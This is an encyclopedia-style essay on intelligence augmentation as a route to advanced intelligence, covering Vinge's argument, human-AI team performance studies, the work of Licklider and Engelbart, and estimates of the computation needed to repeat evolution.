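# Intelligence augmentation as a path to advanced intelligence: the case for humans coupled to machines, and how it has fared

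## The claim that augmented humans would come before thinking machines

Intelligence augmentation (IA), also called intelligence amplification, means raising what people can do intellectually by giving them tools, methods and connections to other people. Examples include an accountant's spreadsheet and a pilot's checklist. IA is usually contrasted with autonomous AI, a machine system that does intellectual work without a person taking part in the steps, such as a spam filter. Since 1960, when the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a close partnership between people and computers, a line of thinkers has argued that greater-than-human intelligence would come first from augmented people, or could come only from them. The alternative is the silicon-only route, in which autonomous AI reaches greater-than-human intelligence without humans as part of the system.

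People already do much of their remembering, calculating and reasoning with the help of notes, instruments and other people, which is called externalised cognition. Someone who multiplies 347 by 86 on paper writes down the partial products instead of memorising them, and someone who asks a colleague for a date relies on the colleague's memory. The more ambitious kinds of augmentation also need coupling, a two-way link in which person and tool keep changing what the other does next. Unlike a paper map, a navigation app computes a new route when a driver misses a turn, and the driver then responds to the new route.

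The idea of amplifying intelligence is older than Licklider's proposal. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) argued that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right item from a set of possibilities, and that people can amplify this power of selection much as an engine amplifies muscle. In his essay *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, from the same year, a man chooses between two plumbers, which is one bit of selection, and his secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 others, which is 15.6 bits. Ashby wanted a machine that would select better than its designer could, not just help a human think, which brings his amplifier close to autonomous AI by the definitions above. Principia Cybernetica Web's encyclopaedia entry *Intelligence Amplification* illustrates his idea with a chess program that surpasses its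 programmer.

### Vinge's argument

The best-known argument for the human route came from Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. At a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He called the event the Singularity, because he thought the old ways of modelling human affairs would fail beyond it. He saw four ways it could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Interfaces might become so intimate that the user counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge complained that people who spoke of superhuman intelligence usually had only an AI project in mind. He gave the name IA to the work on networks and interfaces, and made a case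 for it that comes to this:

1. In humans, the hardest problems of developing an intelligence already have a solution.
2. Building up from ourselves should be easier than finding out what we really are and then building machines that are all of that.
3. Every advance gives such a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or artistic, that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first.
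4. Augmentation is therefore probably the easier road to greater-than-human intelligence.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that building up from ourselves is easier than building a mind from scratch. Vinge observed that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could, already in 1993, probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also offered a biological precedent, which he admitted was conjectural, that life may have begun as an adjunct to something simpler, growing on crystals before it could do without them. This precedent is a little awkward for his case because life eventually stopped needing the crystals. The weak point in the argument is the assumption that engineers must understand a mind before they can build one. If some procedure could produce the ability without the understanding, the comparison of difficulty would change. Natural selection was such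 a procedure, but whether silicon systems could ever have the time to repeat it is disputed.

Competition supports the argument less than its place in the list suggests, because it is a reason to expect progress on both augmentation and thinking machines and doesn't show which will come first. Vinge raised it earlier in the essay to explain why governments could not prevent the Singularity, and there he wrote of "every advance in automation". A firm gains an advantage from software that makes its engineers faster, but also from software that lets it do without them.

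Retellings of Vinge's essay tend to omit two qualifications. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but that window covered all four routes. An autonomous machine that surpassed humanity in 2028 would therefore fit his forecast, even though it would contradict his view that IA was the easier route. He also said that he was not proposing to ignore AI research, since advances in AI would often be useful for IA and vice versa. He wanted researchers to treat work on networks and interfaces as being as profound as AI. The projects he suggested included human-computer teams at chess tournaments and decision software that effectively couples user and program, with the user guiding the program as much as the program informs the user.

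### Three versions of the thesis

"Augmentation before AI" can mean at least three things, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave the others afloat.

The precedence claim is that augmented humans come before thinking machines. It can be checked one field at a time by looking for a centaur phase, a period in which human-machine teams beat both the best humans and the best machines. A field in which machines overtook the best people without such a phase would count against the claim. A phase too short for anyone to do much with it would also count against the claim, but more weakly. The test includes beating the best machines because if a team only had to beat an unaided person, Vinge's Ph.D. with a workstation would have settled the question in 1993, and the claim would be true but hardly worth making.

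The replacement claim is that augmented humans make autonomous AI unnecessary, or that autonomous AI is unachievable. The claim that it is unachievable fails in any field where a machine does the whole job, unaided, as well as the best people. The claim that it is unnecessary is about demand, and it fails if organisations that already have well-equipped experts keep paying for systems that work without them. Vinge held neither view. His position was much weaker, and refuting the replacement claim does not address the argument about which route to advanced intelligence is easier.

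The preference claim is that augmentation is the better path to choose, whichever would arrive first if nobody chose, so arrival dates cannot refute it. Evidence would weaken the claim if it showed that people cannot in practice follow or correct the machines they work with, or that augmented people would be more dangerous than the machines they were supposed to keep in check.

Vinge came to accept a cautious version of the preference claim. In a talk for the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, in which reaching superhuman intelligence takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff and thought there were very good arguments that banning research was futile, so he looked for what might make a soft takeoff more likely. Augmentation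 appealed to him because thousands of researchers were already working on it and because it might let people keep up as the takeoff approached. He granted that it might not slow anything down, but he thought it could allow some thoughtful control and that the Internet could bring in advice from very large numbers of people.

In the same talk, Vinge reported an objection from his friend Mike Gannis. In Vinge's paraphrase, humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage", whereas machines designed from scratch could be far less inclined to destroy things. Gannis added that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted all but that last part. He had raised the same objection twelve years earlier, in his 1993 essay, where he warned that augmenting individuals "creates a rather sinister elite" and suggested that a creature built from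 scratch might be kinder than one with a violent evolutionary past.

He proposed encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible. These are sensible answers to the worry about an elite, but they do much less about the baggage, which everybody has. Still, Gannis's objection is a weaker argument for machines than it first sounds. A machine could be gentler than a human, but someone has to make it so, and Vinge had given a reason to doubt that they would. Rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would also make it less able than its unrestrained rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Neither route guarantees good character. The preference claim then depends heavily on the hope that people will be able to keep up. Experimenters can measure whether they do, at least on tasks where someone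 can check the answers.

### Helping the human and beating the machine

A proper test scores the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. The assistance gain is how much better the pair does than the person alone. Synergy is stricter and means that the pair does better than either one alone. Suppose a clerk gets 70% of cases right, a machine gets 90%, and the clerk using the machine gets 85%. The assistance gain is 15 percentage points, but there is no synergy, because the office would get more cases right by letting the machine decide alone.

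*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images. They drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and found that people with AI beat people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI working alone. In those, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone, compared with 0.23 in the earlier analysis.

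These averages cover very different tasks, and the results vary so much that they are a poor guide to any particular job. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the newer analysis, with only small human audits. But the two analyses share almost no studies and find the same pattern, which is fairly good evidence that pairing a person with a capable machine does not automatically produce synergy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that, in the earlier analysis, collaboration helped more where the humans started out better than the AI, and human involvement often lowered performance where the AI was already ahead. This counts against the claim that augmented humans would come first, because as machines improve, they will be ahead on more tasks.

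### The override rule

Some simple bookkeeping shows why a stronger machine is harder to help. Take the common arrangement in which the machine proposes an answer and the person either accepts it or overrides it. The final answer is right if the machine was right and the person accepted, or if the machine was wrong and the person corrected it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out these cases formally for yes-or-no decisions, and the rule follows from their definitions by subtraction:

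*team accuracy = machine accuracy + machine errors the human corrects − right answers the human spoils*

All three quantities on the right are shares of the total number of cases. If *M* is the machine's accuracy, *c* the fraction of its errors that the person corrects and *s* the fraction of its right answers that the person spoils, then

*team accuracy = M + c(1 − M) − sM*

A person who is skilled at spotting a machine's errors can still make its results worse if the machine is usually right. Suppose the machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the person corrects 20% of its wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones. The person then corrects 20 answers and spoils 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5%. The person is four times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, but there are nine times as many right answers to spoil.

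The person helps only if *s* is smaller than *c*(1 − *M*)/*M*. With the rate of fixing held at 20%, the room for mistakes shrinks quickly:

| Machine accuracy | Machine errors per 1,000 cases | Errors the person fixes | Share of right answers the person can spoil before doing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 60 | 8.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 98% | 20 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 1 | 0.1% |

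At 98% the person must leave all but about four in every thousand right answers alone. Few people are that restrained about anything.

When people can override an AI, their corrections and mistakes can nearly cancel out. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the AI was right 66.7% of the time. Participants overrode 35.1% of its wrong recommendations, which added 11.7 percentage points to accuracy. They also overrode 18.4% of its right ones, which removed 12.3 points. The result is 66.1%, the accuracy the researchers observed. When the researchers also showed participants the outcome that the AI predicted, participants accepted more of the right recommendations but caught fewer of the wrong ones, and accuracy did not change significantly.

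The table assumes a constant rate of fixing, but real people's rates vary. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too much on very reliable automation and too little on unreliable automation. A better machine may therefore make its human partner less vigilant, which would reduce both spoiling and fixing. The person must also be able to see the machine's errors. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) analyses rules that combine two partners' answers according to how confident each partner is. In the paper's model, once the partners' errors overlap beyond a certain point, no such rule can beat the better partner. The paper gives the example of two radiologists, each 75% accurate, who trained at the same institution and share its habits. If their errors are correlated at about 0.8, combining their opinions probably gains nothing, while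 at 0.4 it can help. The exact threshold depends on simplifying assumptions, but a person who makes the same mistakes as the machine cannot correct them.

The override rule describes only one arrangement, and others may do better. Like the analysis by Guo and colleagues, it leaves out dialogue in which the partners reach an answer that neither had before. It also leaves out jobs in which person and machine do different parts. This second omission may matter a good deal, because Vaccaro and colleagues found better results on both measures where there was some division of labour, though they caution that this is a correlation. Also, beating the machine is the same as synergy only when the machine alone does better than the person alone.

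Human-AI teams do sometimes outperform both people and AI working alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions in teams with AI systems and could compare the systems' answers. The teams got 81.7% right. People alone got little more than a third right, and always picking the best AI on the team for each question would have yielded only about three quarters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a fact-checking case in which the AI was more accurate than the people overall. The researchers sent people only the cases on which the AI's confidence was low, so they could not spoil its other answers, and gave them evidence to work with. Combined accuracy was 91.3%, against 87.7% for the AI alone.

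That success was fragile even within the same study. As the fact-checkers improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and some other forms of AI assistance began to do harm. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger experiment, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight sets of tasks. People and machines often erred on different items, so combining their judgements could have improved accuracy considerably, but the methods tested were on average only slightly more accurate than the better of the two alone. AI assistance sometimes made people more accurate overall, but it also made them correct the AI's errors less often.

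## The programmes of Licklider and Engelbart, 1957 to 1968

J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart led much of the early work on augmentation by computer. They were interested in research, design and planning, and they had no machine that could do those jobs alone, so they could not compare a person, a machine and the two together. Licklider instead argued from how he spent his own working hours. Engelbart, an electrical engineer, built a system and had his staff work in it every day.

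### Licklider's partnership

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took his model from the fig tree, which relies on one species of insect for pollination while the insect's larvae rely on the tree for food. He wanted people and computers to become partners of that kind, and distinguished this from two other arrangements. In what J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man", the person supplies all the initiative and direction, and the machine extends the arm or the eye. In full automation, the machine works without people. Engineers who aimed for full automation often fell short, and people stayed on to do what could not feasibly be automated. Licklider did not count such systems as symbiotic, because the people in them were there more to help than to be helped. By his standard, a clerk who types in the addresses that a sorting machine cannot read is not a partner, even if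 the two together sort more mail than either could alone.

Computers in 1960 worked on problems that somebody had already thought through. Licklider wanted them to help earlier, when a person doesn't yet know what the problem is and could proceed by trial and error, with the computer turning up flaws in the reasoning. He also wanted them to help people who had to think fast. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and waits until next week for the computer, which takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. The commander gets a 20-foot sheet of numbers suggesting a tactic to explore by simulation, but by then the battle is over. Nearly all of that delay lies outside the machine, so the commander needed a computer that he could interact with as he worked, not a faster processor.

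His evidence that this would help came from a study of himself. He had found no time-and-motion study of technical thinking in the literature, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and saw the answer as soon as the graph was finished. When he needed to compare six experimental results on how well people understand speech against noise, he found that no two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. It took him several hours to convert the data and then a few seconds to compare the results.

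If a computer took over all of the preparation that filled 85% of Licklider's time, and the rest took as long as before, he would do the same thinking in 15% of the time, or about 6.7 times as fast. If the computer only halved the preparation, he would need 57.5% of the time and work about 1.7 times as fast. A large gain therefore requires removing nearly all of the preparation, and even then the remaining human work limits the speedup.

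This is thin evidence, and the exact figure deserves little weight. Licklider was the investigator, the only subject and the judge of what counted as thinking, and he was already interested in the answer. He also found that he was mainly keeping records, so he gave up on the detail he had planned. As a psychologist who studied hearing, he may well have plotted more graphs than a lawyer or a novelist would. He was more or less aware of these problems, and wrote that he hoped his case was not typical but feared it was. His other observation may matter more. He found that his choice of problems had depended largely on what clerical work he could face, rather than on what he could understand. If that is common, better tools change which problems people take on, and a calculation of time saved misses this effect.

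The division of labour Licklider proposed follows the split in his own working day. People would set the goals, "at least in the early years", supply hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely situations, which he thought important because their combined probability is often too large to neglect. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in a clearly secondary role. He expected the division to blur. If person and computer both found relevant precedents, and the computer then suggested what the person already felt was right, it would be hard to say what each had contributed.

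### The obstacles

None of this was possible with the equipment of 1960, and Licklider listed what was missing. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so many users would have to share it. He pictured "thinking centers" within 10 or 15 years that would take over the functions of libraries, with cables joining them to one another and to their users. Storing any real fraction of the technical literature would take billions of bits of memory and, at the prices of the time, billions of dollars, so he proposed to store the numbers and the references and leave the rest in books, whose engineering he admired. The computer would also have to find things by name or pattern without searching every item. He described one promising scheme, Fredkin's "trie memory", in which the computer follows a word letter by letter along a branching path until it reaches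 the entry.

Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle to the partnership he wanted between people and computers. People give one another goals, whereas programmers had to give computers every step. He pointed out that nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with a complete itinerary, and that travellers instead keep reducing the distance that remains. Researchers could address the problem by writing programs that work out their own steps towards a goal, or by building up a stock of ready-made routines that users could call by name and combine. He expected the routines to come sooner, although few people were working on them. Programs that work out their own steps are a branch of AI, so the partnership depended partly on progress in AI, which he also expected to bring the partnership to an end.

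Licklider thought displays and controls were the least advanced part of the technology. On most computers, the best way to communicate with the machine was an electric typewriter, and he knew of no computer equipment as convenient as a pencil and doodle pad. He wanted a desk surface on which person and computer could both write and draw, and a large wall display for teams. He also discussed speech, partly because he thought a general or a company president couldn't be expected to take time off to learn typing. A useful speech recogniser would need a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, and he thought five years might be enough to build one.

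### "10 or 500" years

Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", partly to avoid an argument with other enthusiasts for AI. He already knew of a program that proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high-school students and made similar mistakes. But he expected a "fairly long interim" first, in which the two working together would make the main intellectual advances.

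To estimate how long the interim would last, Licklider relied on a study group that had examined the Air Force's future research problems. The group estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. He reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, though he added that the "15 may be 10 or 500". He thought those years should be the most creative and exciting in humanity's intellectual history.

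This is the precedence claim with a very loose end date. Licklider's joint period would start in about 1965 and end somewhere between 1975 and 2465, a range so wide that the forecast is hard to get wrong. He did commit himself to the order of events. He rejected the replacement claim outright, since he expected autonomous machines to arrive and to win.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) checked these predictions in *Licklider 1960*, with 63 years of hindsight. He gave Licklider credit for seeing that augmentation would last a long time, and thought computers had begun to have some effect on general thinking only in about the previous year. He snickered at the 1980 date and suggested that forecasters write "20 years away" when they have no idea. He was hardest on the speech forecast, which he reckoned was off by 57 years. That comparison is a little unfair, because Licklider had in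 mind clear dictation with a limited vocabulary, while Karpathy was asking when the software became good enough for casual use. Still, the interim has clearly lasted more than 15 years, though there is now reason to ask whether the main advances in mathematics still come from humans and computers working together.

### Engelbart's augmented human

Engelbart (1986) recalled that he came to the subject after deciding in 1951 that the difficulty of humanity's problems was growing faster than people's ability to cope with them. He then pictured himself at a large screen, like those on the radar consoles he had once serviced, working with text and diagrams while other people worked at screens attached to the same computer. He joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California and spent several years developing a theory, mostly alone. For a while he hoped that the new field of AI would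 overlap with his own, but everyone he approached, in whatever discipline, restated his aims in their own terms, which made them sound much duller.

Engelbart (1962) set out the theory in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report to the Air Force. He defined his goal as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex situation, understand it and solve its problems. He began with an imaginary architect at a screen about three feet across, designing a building for a steep hillside. The architect tries out layouts and enters wall thicknesses, while a computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk", redraws the scene from any angle. The computer also calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect can hand over the finished design, with the notes and reasoning behind it, for a builder or client to explore and add to.

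The framework behind the example starts from the observation that educated people are heavily augmented already. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart sorted the means into four kinds:

- *Artefacts* are physical objects for handling things or symbols, such as a typewriter.
- *Language* covers the concepts into which people divide the world and the symbols they attach to them.
- *Methodology* means the procedures and strategies by which people organise their work.
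- *Training* brings a person's skill with the other three to the point where they are of use.

Engelbart called a person and their tools and methods an H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained. A change in one part of the system can make changes in the others worthwhile. His example was a typewriter with a pen-like reader that copies any line the writer sweeps it across. At first it only saves retyping. But a writer who can rearrange a draft easily can also start with a disorderly one, follow more complicated trains of thought and keep files that would otherwise be too much trouble. An estimate based only on the retyping saved would miss most of the machine's value.

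Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplification" because he had no plan to raise anyone's native intelligence. He accepted it after deciding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system, which shows more intelligence than an unaided human could. That standard requires only an assistance gain, meaning that the human does better with the machine than without it. He also wrote of "synergism", by which he meant that the combined effect of the parts exceeds the sum of their separate effects. This is different from outperforming whichever of the human or the machine does better alone.

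He also argued that work could begin with existing equipment, without waiting for an explanation of how the mind works or for more intelligent computers. He would find out by trial what helped. Vinge later drew on the same idea of building on people as they are to argue that augmentation is the easier path.

### The brick and the pencil

The more ambitious part of the framework extended a hypothesis by the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who had argued that the structure of a language limits how its speakers see the world. Engelbart added that a culture's tools for handling symbols outside the head, such as pencils and paper, affect both its language and its capacity for intellectual work. He and his colleagues illustrated this by writing with a pencil tied to a brick, because he found it simpler to make the tools worse than to improve them and imagine the results.

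People writing with a pencil tied to a brick were slower and less precise than with an ordinary pencil or a typewriter. They could hurry only by writing larger, and writing the passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm. Engelbart then asked how a civilisation with nothing better would have developed. He thought its commerce and government would have kept different records and so developed differently. He also expected that fewer people would have bothered with long calculations or careful written arguments, and that fewer new concepts would have resulted.

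The experiment showed only that it is hard to write with a brick. Nobody tried to solve a problem or learn a concept with it, so the idea that slower handwriting would lead to different thoughts is conjecture. It is plausible, because a method such as long division is of little use to people who cannot easily write down the intermediate results. But the experiment works best as an illustration of a limitation that people would never notice if everybody had always had it. Engelbart (1963) left the brick out of *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a shortened version of the report. In both versions he called for a proper test of his ideas and a measurement of the gains, "if any".

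### A group that builds its own tools

Yet the research plan postponed careful measurement. Engelbart had once favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects and thorough record-keeping. By 1962 he preferred to tell a group of four to six people to make themselves better at their own job, and leave them to it. He wrote that any progress would be obvious, and that if it was not obvious after a year or so, it would be time to bring in more science.

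Engelbart wanted the researchers to start with computer programming. A programmer can work on realistic problems alone, and there is an unusually clear test of whether the result works, which is to run the program. Most importantly, the researchers were programmers themselves, so any tool that improved programming would help them build the next tool faster. Suppose each round of tool-building makes the group 10% faster at everything, including building tools. After ten rounds it works about 2.6 times as fast, compared with twice as fast if the gains merely added up. This assumes that every round brings another 10%, though the easy improvements may come first. Engelbart expected the opposite, because dozens of disciplines had something to contribute and each improvement would lead to others, but he had no figures to support this.

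Engelbart struggled to find funding, and one agency turned him down because Palo Alto was too far from the centres of computer expertise. In late 1962, Licklider became head of a new computing office at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department. As Engelbart told it, Licklider had advertised man-computer symbiosis so widely that he could hardly refuse to fund him. The project began in early 1963, but Licklider asked the group to work through a shared computer in Santa Monica, hundreds of miles away, and the first year produced very little. Support from NASA then kept the programme going.

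By 1968 the group had 12 workstations sharing one computer. Engelbart and English (1968) reported in *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* that the researchers were also their own subjects. They were trying to do all their work on the system, including plans, programs, memos and much of their communication with one another. Each workstation had a screen, a keyboard and a hand-held pointing device on wheels, which they called a mouse. In the laboratory's own experiments on speed and accuracy, the mouse did better than a light pen or a joystick. Users could also enter letters and commands with one hand by pressing combinations of keys on a five-key handset, while the other hand moved the mouse. Users needed about five hours of practice before the handset was worth using.

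The group stored its writing as numbered statements in an outline, with links from any statement to any other. A user could display only the top levels, only the first line of each statement, or only the statements that mentioned a chosen word. A skilled user might change the view several times in as many seconds. The nearest equivalent on paper was to cut up the pages and staple the pieces together, which people seldom did just to study a document. Newcomers usually disliked reading text in this form at first but later came to prefer it.

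### The 1968 demonstration and what became of it

Engelbart showed the system to a computing conference in San Francisco on 9 December 1968. OPB (2023), an Oregon broadcaster, puts the audience at more than 1,000 and the length at 90 minutes. He sat at a workstation on the stage while a projector showed his display on a screen 22 feet by 18. According to the outline in the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Doug's 1968 Demo*, he edited text and followed links on a map of his route from work to home, then brought in colleagues at the laboratory in Menlo Park by video. One of them, Bill Paxton, shared his screen and helped demonstrate ways of finding information. Jeff Rulifson showed how the software was written and linked within the system. Charles Irby, in *Doug Engelbart Introduction*, recalled going in without knowing what to expect and being "completely blown away".

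Much of what they saw is now ordinary, including the mouse, linked text, multiple windows, shared screens and video calls. SRI's *The inspiration behind the technology at your fingertips today* credits the event with influencing Xerox, Apple and Microsoft. SRI is not a neutral judge of its own laboratory, but the resemblance to later computers is easy to see. Licklider had expected people to write and draw on a surface shared with their computers, but, as Karpathy noted, the keyboard and mouse prevailed instead.

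Few people adopted other parts of the programme. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* states that technology was never the main focus of Engelbart's research. He distinguished the "Tool System" of hardware, software and other artefacts from the "Human System" of language, skills and working methods, and he wanted people to redesign the two together. He was prepared to consider changes that took years of special training. Buyers adopted the tools one at a time and mostly kept their old ways of working. The five-key handset never became standard equipment, although it took less time to learn than touch typing.

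Engelbart had predicted something like this in 1962. He wrote that if change were left to the market, new equipment would arrive slowly and people would change their habits a little at a time, so he wanted a research programme to lead the way. His own programme did so for a while, but from 1974 its sponsors increasingly paid for work towards other organisations' targets, and his own line of research virtually stopped. The laboratory had grown to about 45 people by 1976, but in 1977 SRI broke it up and transferred the system to a commercial firm, Tymshare. Engelbart later said that it isn't the market's fault if someone tries to sell it something it isn't ready for.

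A defender of Engelbart can therefore argue that people have tested only half of his proposal, and that disappointing results don't count against him when users received a new tool with little training and no change in their methods. The argument has some merit, but if augmentation works well only after people have retrained and reorganised their work, it is at a disadvantage against any machine that needs neither. Engelbart could not persuade even his admirers to make the effort.

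The programme did establish a large assistance gain in handling documents and programs, and a method for producing more such gains. Nobody measured the overall gain, and the satisfied users had built the system themselves, but the advantage over paper for rearranging and searching text was large enough to leave little doubt. The group had only its own impressions to judge whether it had met its stated goal of understanding hard problems better or solving them sooner.

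No one tested the system against an autonomous machine either, because no machine could design software or write a research plan. Engelbart and English wrote that question answering would undoubtedly help people to study documents, but their system couldn't do it. In terms of the override rule, the machine's accuracy on the group's real work was close to zero, so a person had almost no right answers to spoil. The human-machine team beat the best machine by default, and this result could not show how such a team would fare once the machine could do the work itself.

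## The objection that silicon had no time to evolve

Engelbart's team had no competition from machines in 1968, because no machine could design software. Several later writers argued that machines would be unable to compete with augmented humans for a very long time. Human intelligence took billions of years to evolve, and engineers have had electronic computers for less than a century. If building a mind in silicon alone requires repeating that evolution, the effort is hopeless for now, and augmented humans would come first by default because they start with brains that have already evolved.

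### Wreckage on the beach and fast insects

The physicist Stephen Hsu made this objection in his 2015 Nautilus article *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*. He described AI as a search through an effectively infinite landscape of possible programs. Nature had solved this problem by brute force, in a huge computation involving trillions of evolving creatures. Engineers might soon have hardware that could run a human-level mind, but they had little idea how to find the tiny fraction of programs that would produce such a mind. Hsu compared confident AI experts to islanders who see the wreckage of wartime aircraft and suppose they could make aluminium propellers. He argued that we underestimate how hard intelligent creatures are to make because we see them everywhere.

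Hsu also doubted that researchers could systematically improve systems without understanding them more deeply, though one of them might get lucky with a design. He hoped that genetic enhancement would produce researchers capable of the work.

The futurist Alexander Chislenko raised a related problem in 1998, in a comment on Vinge's essay. If programmers can already model the intelligence of a small insect, he argued, then having a million times the memory and speed in 40 years will give them only a great many very fast insect-level intelligences. Anything more intelligent would need a better design, which he thought could come only from slow human engineers or automatic evolution. He considered evolution promising, but it needs many rounds of testing, and few people would allow those tests on a nuclear power station or in a heart transplant.

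Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, argued in *Ecology of Intelligence* (2019) that machines would not outstrip people soon "because the engineering substrate just isn’t there". He expected the crossover to take decades, if not centuries. He granted that machines were far faster, and he thought engineers could match many of the brain's strengths, such as its compact three-dimensional layout and its ability to repair itself. But a neuron has thousands of connections, while he estimated that a unit of semiconductor technology has perhaps a hundred. Brains also grow from sophisticated units that copy themselves, and engineers had nothing like that.

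Wilczek added that people learn by acting in the world, which looks slow but brings in an enormous amount of information. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, goes further than Wilczek and argues that intelligence needs a body. Wilczek thought an engineered system could in principle do anything a human can, because human minds are made of matter too, but he expected it to take a long time.

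### What the objection assumes

Hsu's argument holds only if the search is blind, meaning the searcher learns whether a variant works but not how to improve it. It also requires that engineers borrow nothing evolution has already produced and need roughly the resources that evolution used. Wilczek's argument instead depends on the assumption that a computer must share the brain's physical construction to do the brain's work.

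The inventor Ray Kurzweil disputed some of this in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier had written that evolution "has never found a way to be any speed but very slow". Kurzweil answered that evolution speeds up, because each stage supplies more powerful methods for the next. The first steps took billions of years, the main body plans tens of millions, and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. This list is a bit too convenient, since anyone looking back can pick smaller steps as they get closer to the present. Kurzweil's better point was that engineers didn't have to evolve a mind from scratch. He agreed with Lanier that a giant evolutionary program would get stuck, but expected engineers to study the brain's regions and reproduce their methods instead.

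One of Kurzweil's figures also shows what is wrong with the phrase "brute force". He estimated that the human genome, without its repetitions, contains about 23 million bytes of useful information. That is 184 million binary digits, which can be filled in about 10 to the power of 55 million different ways. The computer scientist Eric Baum roughly estimated that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Unless workable designs for a mind are extraordinarily common, evolution could not have found one by trying genomes at random. Natural selection must have reached one through many small improvements, each useful in itself. It may still have needed a great deal of luck. But the objection doesn't account for the large advantage that a search has when it can tell which changes are improvements.

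### The price of repeating evolution

Baum's estimate comes from *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), which also estimates how much computation it would take to repeat evolution. Shulman and Bostrom left out everything before nervous systems, because an engineer with an electricity supply doesn't need to reinvent cell chemistry. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, a generous figure, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. That makes 10²⁵ neurons alive at any moment. Humans add very little to this total, since before farming there were fewer than 10 million of them, with under 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

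The next step was to estimate how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron. A very simple model needs about 1,000 arithmetic operations for each second of the neuron's activity. A realistic electrical model needs 1.2 million, and the most detailed models need 1,000 to 10,000 times that. Models that lump neurons together need only a hundredth or a thousandth as many operations as the very simple model. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than real time. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that it would need to sustain between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second for that year. The fastest supercomputer of the day could perform 10¹⁶, and they thought that even another century of improvement at the usual rate would not close the gap.

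The low end of their range looks like a mistake. With 10²⁵ neurons, a billionfold speed-up and one operation per neuron per second, the product is 10³⁴ operations per second, a thousand times the printed figure. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total for a year runs from about 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

Ajeya Cotra, who published a widely read forecast of AI progress in 2020, reached nearly the same low end by a different count. Her framework treats computing power as a key bottleneck on progress, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. She compared the computation needed to train an AI with several biological yardsticks, of which evolution required the most computation. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes her assumptions that our average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode worm and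 that about 10²¹ such ancestors were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10⁴¹ operations over a billion years, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds. A billion years is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but the difference hardly matters here.

According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives a newer estimate of almost 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

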